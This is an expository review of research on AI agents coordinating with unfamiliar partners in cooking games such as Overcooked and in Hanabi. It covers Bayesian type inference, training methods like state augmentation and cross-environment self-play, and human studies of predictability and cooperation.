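If the person fits neither type and carries onions back and forth, alternating single steps clockwise and anticlockwise, each pair of steps multiplies the odds of "clockwise" by 4.5/8, or about 0.56. After 20 steps, the agent assigns 99.7% to "anticlockwise", although the person has gone each way equally often. Because the probabilities across the library must add up to 1, a type that fits badly can still get a high probability if the other fits worse.

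A third type that goes either way with probability ½ would solve part of the problem. If all three types were equally likely at the start, the agent would assign the third type a probability of 99% after the same 20 steps. But a designer has to think of that type beforehand, and identifying it doesn't tell the agent which way the person will go next.

### From known teammates to PLASTIC

According to *RecBayes* (2025), the first studies of Stone and colleagues' challenge assumed that the agent already knew both the team and the task, so it only had to plan. Methods for identifying the team followed in 2013, the same year that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy proposed a type-based method called HBA. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) notes that they applied HBA to tasks with real people, using types designed by experts.

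PLASTIC, a framework from the mid-2010s, builds its library from experience with earlier teammates. The thesis *Making friends on the fly* describes two versions. PLASTIC-Model learns models of past teammates and uses them to plan during the task. PLASTIC-Policy learns a policy for cooperating with each past team and chooses among these policies. Mirsky and colleagues explain that planning with models of individuals works better when familiar kinds of teammate appear in a new combination, while choosing among existing policies works better for large or continuous tasks.

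PLASTIC-Policy identifies a team by comparing the latest change in the situation with its records of past teams. For each past team, it finds the recorded situation closest to the one just before the change, then checks how closely what followed in the record matches what has just happened. The closer the match, the higher the probability it assigns to that team. Barrett and Stone (2015), in *Cooperating with Unknown Teammate*, tested this in a simulated robot soccer task where attackers try to score on half a pitch.

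In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016) tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams on one task and 7 on another. Independent developers wrote the teammates, and the researchers did nothing to make them resemble the ones in PLASTIC's library. PLASTIC still found useful similarities and adapted quickly. This is better evidence than a test with partners from the designer's own training program, but the method depends on some similarity between old and new teammates. *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates* (2022) tries to reduce that dependence by adding transfer learning, which reuses knowledge from earlier teams while the agent learns about a new one.

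### Learned strategies and partners who change

Some newer methods learn the types as well, using an encoder like GAMMA's, which gives similar numbers to partners who play alike. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) combines this with belief updating in an agent called TALENTS:

1. A variational autoencoder learns from recorded games between programs.
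2. A clustering algorithm divides the learned strategies into groups, which serve as the types.
3. The agent trains with generated partners from every group. During training it knows which group its partner comes from, so it can learn a different response to each.
4. With a new partner, each group predicts the partner's next action. The agent raises the weight of groups that predicted well and plays the response for the group with the highest weight.

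Ordinary Bayesian updating is slow to notice when a partner changes strategy, because one type may already have nearly all the probability. TALENTS uses an algorithm called fixed share, which gives every type back a little weight at each step. If w̃(c) is the weight of group c after the usual update and there are K groups, the new weight is

w(c) = (1 − α) w̃(c) + α/K.

Suppose the cook in the earlier example takes ten clockwise steps and then turns round. With Bayes' rule alone, the agent needs eight anticlockwise steps before "anticlockwise" becomes the more probable type, but with α = 0.05 it needs two. The researchers tested this by replacing a simulated partner with a different one halfway through a game. A version without weight sharing failed to recognise the new partner and earned less in the second half.

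They then recruited 119 people online for a cooking game with two recipes and time limits on orders. Each person played one four-minute round with TALENTS, one with GAMMA and one with a plain best response to a partner population. Team scores differed significantly between the agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003), and TALENTS beat both alternatives. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the score analysis probably included about 86 people after the researchers removed games with inactive players. GAMMA is the more informative comparison because it also trains with generated partners. TALENTS probably outperformed it because of how TALENTS groups and tracks strategies, but the study with people did not test those parts separately.

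The paper also says that with a truly new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar strategy from training. But the mathematics only limits how much worse the agent predicts its partner's actions than the best sequence of types would. It doesn't limit how much reward the agent loses. Two partners may act alike most of the time but need different responses when a collision is imminent. The researchers acknowledge that the agent can generalise only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data.

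### Choosing among specialists

The theory-of-mind study that introduced Alice and Bob's number game trains a separate policy for each group of partners. "Theory of mind" here means inferring what a partner intends to do. The method, TBS, groups partners by how well they work together. For two training runs A and B, the similarity is

s(A, B) = [J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴮ) + J(π₁ᴮ, π₂ᴬ)] / [J(π₁ᴬ, π₂ᴬ) + J(π₁ᴮ, π₂ᴮ)].

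In the corridor, two runs that keep to the same side have a similarity of 1, and two that keep to opposite sides have a similarity of 0. This measure excludes differences in style that don't affect teamwork.

During play, one network trained on all the groups predicts the partner's intention, such as fetching an onion from the pile. Each group also has its own network, which predicts what a member of that group would intend. The agent selects the specialist for the group whose network's predictions have been closest to those of the general network.

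*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports that TBS matched or beat a single best response in six of seven fully visible kitchens, and in all seven when the agents had a restricted view. Both methods improved when the partner pool in Counter Circuit grew from 5 to 75, but TBS improved more. An older method that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule chose the ideal partner's action more often than TBS did, but scored lower on average. The test partners were all programs trained by the same general method as the pool, so a library of specialists suited them unusually well. The researchers did not test TBS with people.

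### Partners who are out of view

Identifying a partner's strategy is harder when the agent often cannot see them. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, studied this in a cooking game where each player sees only the 7 × 7 tiles around them. While its partner is out of sight, their agent, PIP, estimates where the partner is, where they will be up to 20 steps later, and what they will do. It predicts the partner's next few actions separately from their longer-term habits.

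The location estimate uses the limit on how far a partner can move. A partner who disappeared four steps ago, for example, can be at most four tiles from where the agent last saw them. After 50 steps without a sighting, this limit rules out few locations, so the training target treats every area of the map as equally likely. The networks learn from records of what the partner did, but during play the agent has only its own observations.

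The researchers also tested PIP with 66 people, who each played one two-minute game with PIP, one with GAMMA and one with GOAT. PIP averaged 476 points, against 356 for GAMMA and 370 for GOAT, and 48 of the 66 people ranked it the easiest partner to cooperate with.

PIP also trained with better simulated partners, so its predictions do not explain the whole difference. In one kitchen, with programs as partners, GAMMA scored 163. Adding the predictions alone raised this to 183, improving the simulated partners alone raised it to 182, and doing both raised it to 249. When the researchers blocked the predictions in a trained PIP agent, its scores fell most with the partners it saw least often. This is good evidence that PIP uses its estimates of unseen partners, at least when those partners are programs.

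### Learning from one game to the next

*CooT* describes an agent that adapts to a partner using records of their earlier games together. The agent is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It uses in-context learning, which means its parameters stay fixed while its actions change as records of recent games accumulate in its input. The training data came from 36 simulated partners, each with hidden preferences such as avoiding dishes, and from the best response to each one. The network learned to predict the best response from five recorded games and the current situation.

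With a new partner, the agent starts with no records and adds one after each game, so only its first game counts as zero-shot coordination. When paired with unfamiliar programs, it improved over about 15 games. When the researchers suddenly replaced one partner with another, the agent took an average of 3.67 games to recover, with a range of one to six. Adjusting another agent's parameters during play produced little or no improvement.

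The researchers also recruited 36 people, who each played eight games in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. HSP and MEP train with varied partners, while the clone was trained to imitate the play in the same best-response games that CooT learned from.

| Agent | Average score | Rating for adaptivity | People who ranked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 63.5 ± 9.5 | 3.1 | 18 |
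| MEP | 53.0 ± 5.1 | 2.9 | 8 |
| Clone of best responses | 51.0 ± 3.8 | 1.8 | 5 |
| HSP | 40.5 ± 5.2 | 2.2 | 5 |

CooT led by a clearer margin in people's preferences than in score. People rated it only slightly more adaptive than MEP, which keeps no memory between games. But in written comments, nine people described CooT as adapting, compared with three to five for each of the other agents.

### Mistakes at the start

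An adaptive agent can make its worst mistakes before it has learned anything about its partner. TBS starts every game with a randomly chosen specialist, and the CooT agent starts with an empty record. One participant wrote that the CooT agent "would block me at first" but then improved. Early blocking loses a few points in a kitchen game, but a robot that is still learning may bump into someone.

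One reply is that the agent can wait until it has enough evidence. Suppose that acting on a guess earns 1 point if the guess is right and loses c points if it is wrong, while waiting earns nothing. If the guess is right with probability p, acting is worthwhile only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 9, the agent needs a probability above 0.9, which it reaches after two clockwise steps in the earlier example. With c = 99, it needs more than 0.99, which takes four steps. Waiting therefore has little downside if the types are accurate and standing still is harmless. But waiting doesn't protect the person who carries onions back and forth, because the agent eventually becomes more than 99% sure of the wrong type.

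Another reply is to start with better information. If 81% of people in a corridor keep right, as in the French experiment, a robot can start with a probability of 0.81 that a person will keep right, instead of 0.5. *CooT* suggests filling the empty record with games from similar partners. Both remedies use data about earlier partners, so adaptation complements such data more than it replaces them.

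### When both partners adapt

People adapt too, and this can undo the agent's efforts. Two walkers who block each other may both step aside, block each other again, and repeat the process. Suppose the person changes sides with probability p and the robot with probability r. They get past each other only if exactly one of them changes, which has probability

p(1 − r) + r(1 − p) = p + r(1 − 2p).

If p is above ½, the chance of getting past falls as r rises, so the robot should stay where it is. With a person who changes sides 90% of the time, a robot that stays where it is gets past on 90% of attempts, while one that always changes sides gets past on only 10%. If p is below ½, the robot should change sides. Adapting well therefore requires predicting how the person will respond to the robot, as well as knowing what they have done so far.

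One solution, called leading, is for the agent to choose actions that steer its teammates towards a good joint strategy. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, in *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate*, treat leading as a form of collaboration in two-player teams. Mirsky and colleagues describe methods that lead by assuming teammates will play a best response. Other methods learn how a partner's strategy changes from one encounter to the next. Carroll and colleagues saw an accidental version of leading when people learned a self-play agent's rigid route and kept out of its way. This can improve the score, but the person has to do all the adjusting.

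The recent experiments provide little evidence about partners who adapt to each other. The partner-switching tests of TALENTS and CooT changed the partner on a schedule, not in response to the agent's actions. The people in the other tests could adapt, but the studies did not separate their learning from the agent's. One person found the CooT agent best at the beginning and confusing after several rounds. This might reflect mutual adjustment, but a single comment is weak evidence.

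Old information may add to the difficulty. The CooT agent averaged 41.1 points in Coordination Ring when it had a record of five past games and 36.0 when it had seven. The researchers think older games become a poor guide to the partner's current behavior as the agent changes its own play.

### Short encounters

Many encounters with strangers end before an agent can learn much. Two people passing in a corridor, for example, meet for only seconds. In the study with people, a game with the CooT agent lasted about 40 seconds, so 15 games would take about ten minutes. TALENTS and PIP adapt within a single game, and their results with people show that two to four minutes can be enough time to adapt in a kitchen. Neither study tested encounters as short as a corridor meeting.

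An agent needs more time when the types behave more alike. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, two steps are enough to reach 95%. If a clockwise step had probability 0.55 under one type and 0.45 under the other, the agent would need to see 15 clockwise steps in a row.

An agent can also act in ways that reveal its partner's intentions sooner. A robot might move to one side while a person is still far away and watch how they respond, leaving time to correct a mistake. Mirsky and colleagues include such knowledge-producing actions among those available to an ad hoc agent. But rewarding them in training does not guarantee better teamwork. A method called PACE gives agents a bonus for interactions that help identify their partner. *CooT* adapted PACE for five kitchens, where it averaged 36 points with unfamiliar programs. HSP, the method this version was built on, averaged 56, and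 the CooT agent averaged 69.

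## Whether failures come from conventions or from unfamiliar situations

An agent trained by self-play may fail with a stranger because it follows a private convention, like a walker who keeps left when the other keeps right. It may also fail because the stranger leads it into a situation it never met in training. For example, a cooking agent trained only with copies of itself may do nothing useful once a person leaves plates all over the counters. This second explanation concerns state coverage, the share of possible situations that an agent met in training.

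Two guessing games illustrate the difference. In Cat and Dog, Alice uses a light to tell Bob which animal she sees. Bob has seen the light both on and off many times, but no amount of practice can tell him which animal a stranger means by it. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) changes the game so that it needs no convention. Alice presses any one of several buttons, and each button lights one of two numbered bulbs, depending on the animal she sees. Whether the bulb's number is odd or even always identifies the animal, so Bob can get the answer from any button.

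Agents trained by self-play still failed with new partners in this Button Game. If there are 10 buttons and Alice always presses the same one, Bob sees only two of the 20 bulbs during training, so he does not learn what the others mean. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If agents fail because training covered too few situations, they need practice in more of them, which they can get by playing with copies of themselves. Cross-play scores should then rise whatever conventions the partners follow. If agents fail because their conventions differ, this practice should help little. Agents from separate training runs should do well together when their conventions happen to match and badly when they don't, so they need to learn about other conventions or avoid relying on any particular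 one.

### The explanation Carroll and colleagues left open

Carroll and colleagues had two reasons to doubt that the human clone helped only by exposing the agent to more situations. First, population-based training should produce more robust agents than self-play, but its agents did no better with the human proxy. Second, a planner that makes a new joint plan after every step, from whatever situation it is in, also scored far worse with the proxy than with a copy of itself.

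The population-based result is weak evidence, because the three agents in each population trained together and may have met much the same situations. The planner is a better test, since no situation is unfamiliar to it. Much of its loss seemed to come from expecting its partner, the proxy, to move optimally, when the proxy was much slower. An agent can therefore fail because it misjudges its partner's skill, even if their conventions match and it knows the situation.

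Carroll and colleagues accepted that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. They proposed training one agent to work in arbitrary kitchen layouts. Such an agent might need more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the same ones people use, and self-play might then be enough.

### Practice in situations created by other pairs

Gessler and colleagues began by playing with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released. In Cramped Room, the agents stopped making progress when a person put plates on several counters. They stood in corners or kept putting an onion down and picking it up again. A clash of conventions does not easily explain this, because each agent could have done every step of making soup alone.

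The researchers then tested state coverage directly in the five standard kitchens. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and another ten with a procedure called state augmentation:

1. Every agent plays with every other agent, and the researchers save every tenth situation from these games.
2. Each agent trains with its own copies, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved situation.
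3. The researchers repeat both steps ten times, keeping the total amount of training the same as for ordinary self-play.

Each agent practises with its own copies in situations that other pairs have created, but never trains with an agent from another run. The table gives the average scores.

| Kitchen | Self-play: own copies | Self-play: cross-play | State augmentation: own copies | State augmentation: cross-play |
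|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with each other. In the other three, state augmentation raised cross-play scores, closing 87% of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in Forced Coordination, 58% in Counter Circuit and 40% in Coordination Ring. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor state coverage causes most of the gap, and that the original game poses no meaningful challenge for zero-shot coordination.

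They also give a theoretical reason. Both players see the whole kitchen, so each can work out every optimal joint plan from the current situation and follow its part of one. At the next step, each can see what the other did and plan again. The players fail only if they choose plans that clash immediately. Most of the standard kitchens have few good strategies, so such clashes should be uncommon.

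The conclusion is too strong for Coordination Ring, where two cooks who circle in opposite directions do clash immediately. State augmentation left 60% of the gap there, partly because some agents found better strategies and scored more with their own copies. Gessler and colleagues themselves suggest that ordinary self-play agents fail in this kitchen because two strategies are equally good and each leads to situations that agents that learned the other have not met. If so, conventions and unfamiliar situations both contribute to the failure.

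The remedy may also affect conventions. Suppose a saved situation has both cooks already moving anticlockwise. An agent that normally goes clockwise learns to continue anticlockwise from there, so it starts to choose its direction based on the situation. All ten agents also draw on the same collection of situations, which independent designers would not share.

Cross-play can miss failures that occur with people. In Cramped Room, the agents scored almost as well with each other as with their own copies, yet a person could make similar agents fail by leaving plates on the counters. Agents trained by the same method may all avoid the situations that people create. Gessler and colleagues did not test their state-augmented agents with people, so the experiment explains failures between programs better than failures with people.

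### Kitchens where agents need to communicate

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 as a harder test, in which recipes vary and each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen. In their experiments, cooks could see two tiles in each direction and started in random positions. The pair lost 20 points for a wrong soup. In the new layouts, only one cook can see which recipe to make, so the other has to learn it from its partner.

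- Grounded Coordination extends Cat and Dog to a kitchen. The informed cook can pay to press a button that displays the recipe, or can signal for free by a private code, such as leaving an ingredient on a particular counter.
- Test-Time Protocol has no such button, but both cooks find out whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to establish a code during the game.
- Demo Cook has neither the button nor the feedback. The informed cook can show what to make by carrying the right ingredient to the pot.

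Each type has a simple and a more complex version. The researchers trained ten agents with each method and obtained these average scores.

| Layout | State augmentation: own copies | Self-play: cross-play | State augmentation: cross-play | Other-Play: cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 156 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 165 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
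| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 161 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 137 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 170 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 192 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the first four layouts, state-augmented agents did well with their own copies but averaged below zero with agents from other runs. More practice therefore does not make up for a lack of shared conventions. The other methods also left large gaps, although the Fictitious Co-Play agents learned from a pool of only eight self-play agents and their earlier versions.

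In the simple version of Demo Cook, state augmentation raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, far more than Other-Play did. Players can tell the recipe from an ingredient in the pot without any prior agreement, so unfamiliar situations may account for more of the difficulty in this layout.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* later raised Other-Play's score in this layout to 117 by changing how agents see the kitchen. Gessler and colleagues had given each agent a fixed map of the whole kitchen, whereas the later study centred the view on the agent. The paper attributes the improvement to removing the fixed map, which it says let agents form extra conventions tied to particular positions. But the improvement could also have occurred because a centred view makes different parts of the kitchen look more alike, so that what agents learn in one place carries over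 to another.

An independent audit supports the redesign of the game. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) analysed trained agents in 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including both versions of Overcooked. They measured how much one agent's private information helps predict its partner's actions and, separately, how much an agent needs its own memory. These measures distinguished hidden facts about the environment from information that only a teammate has, and the researchers report that the results confirm the intended difference between the two versions. Agents needed memory to score well in only 43% of all the scenarios.

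### Self-play across many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, carried out an experiment much like the one Carroll and colleagues had proposed. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation or CEC, trains one agent with its own copies in a different kitchen each game. If m is a kitchen drawn from a large set M and J_m is the score in that kitchen, the agent maximises

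E_{m∼M}[ J_m(π, π) ].

A program generates the kitchens by taking the walls of one of the five standard layouts, placing pots, onions, plates and serving areas at random where the cooks can use them, choosing starting positions, and sometimes rotating the result by 90 degrees. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The researchers trained each agent for 3 billion steps. They excluded only the exact arrangements of objects in the five standard kitchens, so the agents had already practised among those kitchens' walls.

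The first test of CEC used a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of a 5 × 5 grid and earn points when they stand on different green squares. Both squares are equally far from both agents, so a self-play pair might learn that the red agent goes up and the blue one goes down. CEC training moved the squares and starting positions from game to game but left out the standard arrangement. When agents from different training runs were paired in that arrangement, they scored 0.931. An agent that responded perfectly to either convention would score 0.955.

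In a harder version, each agent saw only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. CEC agents scored 0.74 with new partners, compared with 0.61 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.03 for self-play. These results suggest that variety can prevent at least some private conventions. However, a high score between CEC agents could also mean that different runs had learned to break the tie in the same way.

Jha and colleagues checked for this problem in Overcooked by pairing CEC agents with agents trained by other methods. CEC agents did about as well in these pairings as agents trained with varied partners. In Counter Circuit, they also found two self-play agents that worked badly together because one circled clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A CEC agent could cooperate with either.

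When CEC agents played with each other in the five standard kitchens, they averaged 130.5 points, more than the agents trained in those kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored zero, as did those trained with E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner acts partly at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions.

Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. CEC had not trained in these kitchens, while the other two agents had. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001) but lower than E3T, and had the fewest collisions with people on average. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of the way is a norm that works in many kitchens, but that it may lower the score when the person plays badly.

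### Virtual variants of one kitchen

In State-Blocked Coordination, Kang and colleagues vary the simulated partners by penalising them for approaching chosen situations. They describe each set of penalties as a virtual environment. The agent always trains in the original kitchen with the original reward, so only its partners vary.

The table gives cross-play scores from their tests, with ten training runs for each method.

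| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | CEC | State-Blocked Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

State-Blocked Coordination had the highest score in all four kitchens, as it did with people. It used 30 million training steps, compared with 3 billion for CEC. Fictitious Co-Play beat CEC in three of the four kitchens, which weakens Jha and colleagues' claim that varied environments are better than varied partners.

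Kang and colleagues tested the method in Counter Circuit with parts of it removed or changed. The full method had a cross-play score of 168. The score fell to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without copies of the agent as partners. It fell to 119 when the blocked situations were chosen uniformly at random, which may put essential places out of bounds. One blocked situation at a time worked best in most kitchens, but two worked better in Coordination Ring.

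The researchers think the method works because the blocked partners cover the conventions that self-play agents adopt. Their records of players' movements support this, since the blocked partners took routes similar to those of self-play agents from different runs. But a partner who takes a new route also puts the agent in new situations, as do the half-trained partners in Fictitious Co-Play. Removing such partners takes away experience with both new conventions and new situations, so it cannot show which one the agent needed.

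### Whether variety breaks conventions

Changing the kitchen during training can make some conventions useless. "Always use the top pot", for example, stops working when the pot moves. Varied kitchens also remove many ties between equally good options. If one route is shorter, agents from every training run have the same reason to take it, just as players in the lever game have a reason to choose the odd lever. CEC's success therefore doesn't show that conventions were never the problem, even though each agent trained only with its own copies.

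Other conventions work in every environment. Suppose an agent trains with a copy of itself in corridors of many lengths and widths. The two copies can pass each other in every corridor if both always keep left, or if both always keep right. Both rules therefore maximize CEC's training objective, and varying the corridors gives the agent no reason to abandon either.

A convention of circling clockwise can survive in the same way, because clockwise movement stays clockwise when the kitchen is rotated by 90 degrees. The convention would also survive mirroring if both copies of the agent saw the same mirror image. Other-Play can break it by mirroring the kitchen separately for each agent, so that one sees clockwise movement where the other sees anticlockwise.

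Zhang and colleagues found that some conventions persist even when self-play agents train across many generated kitchens. The agents in their partner pool, trained with Jha and colleagues' procedure, still differed in which way they went round Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, when holding an onion just below the right-hand pot, some agents tended to move left, while others moved up or used the pot.

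Zhang and colleagues also tested CEC in a foraging task where two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. They varied the goal positions and the partners separately. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals were in new positions. CEC worked with new positions, but its score dropped with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' own method, which varies both partners and environments during training.

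The drop with new partners is good evidence that varied environments do not remove every convention. The comparison with Zhang and colleagues' method is less clear because their agent also learned to predict what would happen next, and removing the prediction component lowered its cross-play scores in Overcooked. Adding varied partners can make training harder. When Jha and colleagues combined CEC with E3T's partly random partners, the average score in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They attribute this to the extra noise and think the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

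### An experiment to separate the causes

A clearer test would keep the situation fixed and change only the partner. Researchers could save the game at the point where an agent and a stranger get stuck, replace the stranger with a copy of the agent, and continue. If the two copies also get stuck, the agent cannot handle the situation and needs training that covers more situations. If the copies carry on normally, the failure comes from a mismatch between the agent and the stranger.

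The mismatch may arise because the stranger is slow or unskilled, rather than because of a convention. In Coordination Ring, a further test could restart the same situation with equally skilled partners, some of whom circle in the agent's direction and some in the opposite direction. If the agent fails only with partners who circle in the opposite direction, a convention is the likely cause. Each run should be short, because a new partner will soon lead the agent into other unfamiliar situations.

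Tessera and colleagues offer a statistical measure of coordination that might seem to make such tests unnecessary. It asks how much one agent's action reveals about the other's at the same moment, beyond what their observations already explain:

I(A₁; A₂ | O₁, O₂).

Here A₁ and A₂ are the two actions, O₁ and O₂ are the observations, and I is mutual information, which is zero when neither action gives any further information about the other. A positive value is consistent with a convention, though Tessera and colleagues note that it can also reflect a sensible division of roles. The measure can also miss a convention. If both copies always keep left, their actions never vary, so the value is zero even though the pair depends completely on the convention.

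The restart test would also work with recordings of people, because it needs only the situation in which the game went wrong. Researchers could apply it to the Cramped Room games where agents stood in corners and to the Coordination Ring games where they kept colliding with people. If the copies fail in Cramped Room but recover in Coordination Ring, training in more situations would help with the plates on the counters but would not be enough on its own to stop the collisions.

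## Whether people find trained partners predictable and cooperative

Games in which a person and an agent get stuck are easy to spot, but a good team score doesn't show how much the agent helped or whether the person could predict what it would do next. A team that serves four soups scores 80 points whether the two passed onions to each other throughout or the person did all the cooking while the agent stood in a corner.

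### Predictability and legibility

Motion is predictable if a person who knows the goal expects it, and legible if a person can infer the goal from it. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa drew this distinction in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013).

Suppose two cups stand side by side and a robot arm reaches for the one on the right. A straight reach is predictable, since anyone who knows which cup is the target would expect the shortest path. But it starts almost exactly like a reach for the left cup, so a person watching can't tell at first which cup to leave alone. If the arm swings out to the right first, its target is clear early, though few people would expect that path.

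In terms of probability, predictability depends on P(motion | goal) and legibility on P(goal | motion). Suppose the observer thinks both cups are equally likely at first. They expect a straight start 80% of the time if the goal is the right cup and 70% of the time if it is the left. After seeing a straight start, they give the right cup a probability of

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 0.53.

If observers think both cups are equally likely at first, and expect the robot to swing wide to the right 10% of the time when it wants the right cup and 1% of the time when it wants the left, then seeing the swing raises their probability that it wants the right cup to 0.1/0.11 ≈ 0.91. A straight start is eight times as likely as the swing when the robot wants the right cup, but it leaves observers almost guessing which cup the robot wants.

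*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) cites an argument by Dragan and colleagues that legibility matters more than predictability when a robot works closely with a person. Siu and colleagues think the same may hold in Hanabi, where players need to work out why each hint was given.

### How people rated their partners in Hanabi

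In the 2021 study, 29 adults each played three games with SmartBot, which follows rules that a programmer wrote, and three with an Other-Play agent, which had the best published cross-play score at the time. Participants didn't know which bot was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it.

Scores with SmartBot and the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (p = .709), but the sample was small and the decks varied, so this does not prove that the bots were equally good. However, when participants compared the bots at the end, they trusted SmartBot more, understood it better, and found it more reliable. Three people reached 24 points with the Other-Play agent, one short of the maximum, and all three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had totalled 70 points over three games with the Other-Play agent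 and 35 with SmartBot.

The ratings after each game were less one-sided. Players' trust in the two bots did not differ significantly. The 10 less experienced players rated the bots about equally, while the 19 who considered themselves experienced rated the Other-Play agent much lower on teamwork, comfort and how well they understood its intentions. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, a news article about the study, reports that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent, which overstates what the less experienced players felt.

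Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is useless with an unpredictable partner. One participant complained about the Other-Play agent: "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Participants reported no clear difference in mental workload between the agents, but their comments suggest that some found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it.

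The study measured predictability by asking whether the agent was reliable, but a person may call a partner unreliable because it plays badly, even if they can predict exactly what it will do. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) asked about predictability directly in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. They had 94 students play two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent derived from human play, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The students then rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

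| Statement about the partner | Person | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was predictable how they would react | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| They made clear what they wanted to achieve | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| They were dependable | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Average of all 15 statements | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The second statement is close to legibility. People rated the rule-based agent about as highly as a person on both properties, so they can find a machine as predictable as a human stranger. They rated the learned agent much lower, but it had trained only with the rule-based agent. Its ratings therefore provide little evidence about methods designed for unfamiliar partners, as opposed to agents trained with a single partner.

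The students also learned whether each partner was a person or a machine before they gave their ratings, which may explain some of the person's small overall lead over the rule-based agent. Hu and colleagues took more care to hide which players were agents in the tests of human-regularised Hanabi play. They gave every player a random username and made the agents wait longer before difficult moves, so that their speed would not reveal them.

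A larger study suggests that people do not dislike learned agents in general. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with eight agents. The team's score poorly predicted which agents people liked, and agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. Attig and colleagues note that people gave lower ratings to agents that made plainly bad moves, such as losing a playable card. An occasional bad move may barely affect the average score, but it gives the partner a reason to doubt every later move.

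Ratings measure how predictable an agent feels. Researchers could test whether people can actually predict it by stopping the game before the agent's turn and asking the person to guess its move. Neither the 2021 study nor Attig and colleagues did this, so the evidence that people find some learned partners unpredictable comes from their impressions.

### Measuring how much partners rely on each other

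Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured cooperation by what the players did. They describe each action in Overcooked by its preconditions, the facts that must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, the facts that it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the earlier action a₁ provides something that the later action a₂ needs:

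add(a₁) ⊆ pre(a₂).

Here add(a₁) is the set of facts that the first action makes true, and pre(a₂) is the set of facts that the second action requires. If one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, the two actions are interdependent.

An interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. The object must end up where the task needs it, such as in a soup, and the players must not pass it in a circle. This means the giver can't get the object back in the same state, and the receiver can't have held it in that state before. Without the second condition, two players could raise the count by handing one onion back and forth.

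The researchers tested four agents that had trained with varied simulated partners: COLE, MEP, HSP and Fictitious Co-Play. They paired the agents with a scripted partner, copies of themselves, a learned human model, and 31 people in the final study. The table shows the results for Counter Circuit, where one player can make soup alone. An "offer" is any action that could have enabled the partner's next step, such as leaving an onion on a counter.

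| Agent | Reward with human model | Reward with people | Constructive interdependencies with people | People's offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 1.9 | 70% |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 0.9 | 82% |
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 1.4 | 81% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 100 | 23 | 1.0 | 98% |

Even the best team with MEP, which earned 80 points, averaged only 1.3 constructive interdependencies. Across the games with people in this kitchen, reward and constructive interdependence were weakly correlated (r = 0.19). Biswas and colleagues conclude that a team can earn a high reward with little cooperation.

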